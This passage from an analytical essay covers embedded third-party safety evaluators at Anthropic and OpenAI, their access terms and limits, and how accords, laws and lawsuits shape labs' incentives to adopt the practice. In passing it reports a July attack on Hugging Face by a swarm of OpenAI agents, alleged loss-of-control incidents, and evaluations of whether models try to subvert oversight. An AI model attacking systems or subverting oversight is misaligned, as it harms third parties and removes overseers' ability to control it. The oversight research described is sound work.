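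METR's access to Anthropic began by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. AFP reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, though critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

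OpenAI's programme followed in mid-November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices | no customer data, legally protected communications or certain details of model architecture |
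| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models try to subvert oversight, over four months | OpenAI can withhold some information and approves which employees it may consult |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | alignment and monitoring in one large training run | a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
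| Goodfire at OpenAI | models during training | works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

These terms come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but critics with no such dispute make similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that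 it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access. He thinks Anthropic has not fully delivered such access either, because both companies have intellectual property to protect. Apollo Research is allowed to explain publicly what limits it worked under, a useful concession because a rival reading its reports will at least know what they could not cover.

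Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of them said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

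Whether OpenAI counts as an adopter depends on the definition of the practice. With s = 4, a laboratory that counts two of its five rivals as adopters would lose 2 a year by adopting the practice itself, but would break even if it counted three.

### How the accord and the laws change the incentives

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the steps are voluntary. The accord could let outsiders observe the safety work of more companies. However, it does little to stop companies from withdrawing, and it does not call for giving evaluators the same access as employees.

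A weaker common promise can also give a company an easier standard to meet. According to ITPro, OpenAI linked its November programme to its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord, and notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He suspects OpenAI is retreating from that pledge to the accord's lower standard, though he hopes the programme will be a step towards the higher one.

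Binding laws can make a commitment harder to reverse. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy. A company can thus make its legally binding promise narrower than its voluntary one and remain free to change the rest. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act covers every such developer that sells in the EU, so a careful company has less to lose there to less careful rivals. It may not help developers observe each other, however, because a regulator may receive information that competitors never see.

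Lawsuits can raise s if a safety practice makes a company less likely to lose them. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Amodei's proposed legislation would mainly affect k. It includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's own 14-day wait gives its competitors an advantage, but a legal requirement would delay the American ones too.

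### A few developers that can change their minds

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments and six signed the White House accord, but by early December embedded evaluation had been documented at only two companies. Those two watch each other and refer to each other by name, so models with a few large players fit this practice better than the mean-field approximation does. Smaller companies may still respond to a general industry standard, but there is little evidence yet of how they have responded to embedded evaluation.

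Under Gale's theorem, a few players will adopt a practice quickly if each can see the others' irreversible choices and respond fast. For AI developers, the relevant reaction time is months rather than hours. Altman responded to Amodei's announcement within a day, but METR's access to Anthropic took about a month to begin, and OpenAI took 65 days to announce signed agreements. Evidence of what the companies do takes even longer to arrive. METR's study of Anthropic's pace began earlier in the year and appeared in November with heavy redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could help others go faster.

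AI companies have also been able to reverse their choices. Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause, and OpenAI's first evaluators received less access than Altman had promised. Matsui and Matsuyama's model, in which developers occasionally revise their choices, fits this behavior better than Gale's. But developers in that model keep each choice until their next chance to revise it, whereas an AI company can revise or reinterpret a voluntary promise at any time.

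The private benefits may grow as more developers adopt. Amodei reports that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. Suppose that a developer without the practice loses recruits worth 2 a year when all its rivals have adopted, and proportionally less when fewer have. With s = 4 and k = 10, the private gain from adopting becomes

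4 - 10(1 - x) + 2x

and the tipping share falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Amodei has an interest in this account, since it supports Anthropic's strategy of competing on safety. Mowshowitz adds that applicants may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

Altman's promise to "do the same" is the clearest documented case of one developer's adoption following another's. But in explaining his own announcement, Amodei had cited AI's growing role in building its successors and a July attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had experienced the attack directly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said that slowing the frontier had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.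 Anthropic's announcement may have persuaded OpenAI to adopt the practice, or only to announce sooner something it was already considering. By the time OpenAI signed its agreements, it had also joined the accord and was facing political pressure over its agents' behaviour. The order of the two companies' announcements can't show how much either influenced the other, because two companies don't allow a comparison like the one Crouzet and colleagues made between Indian districts.
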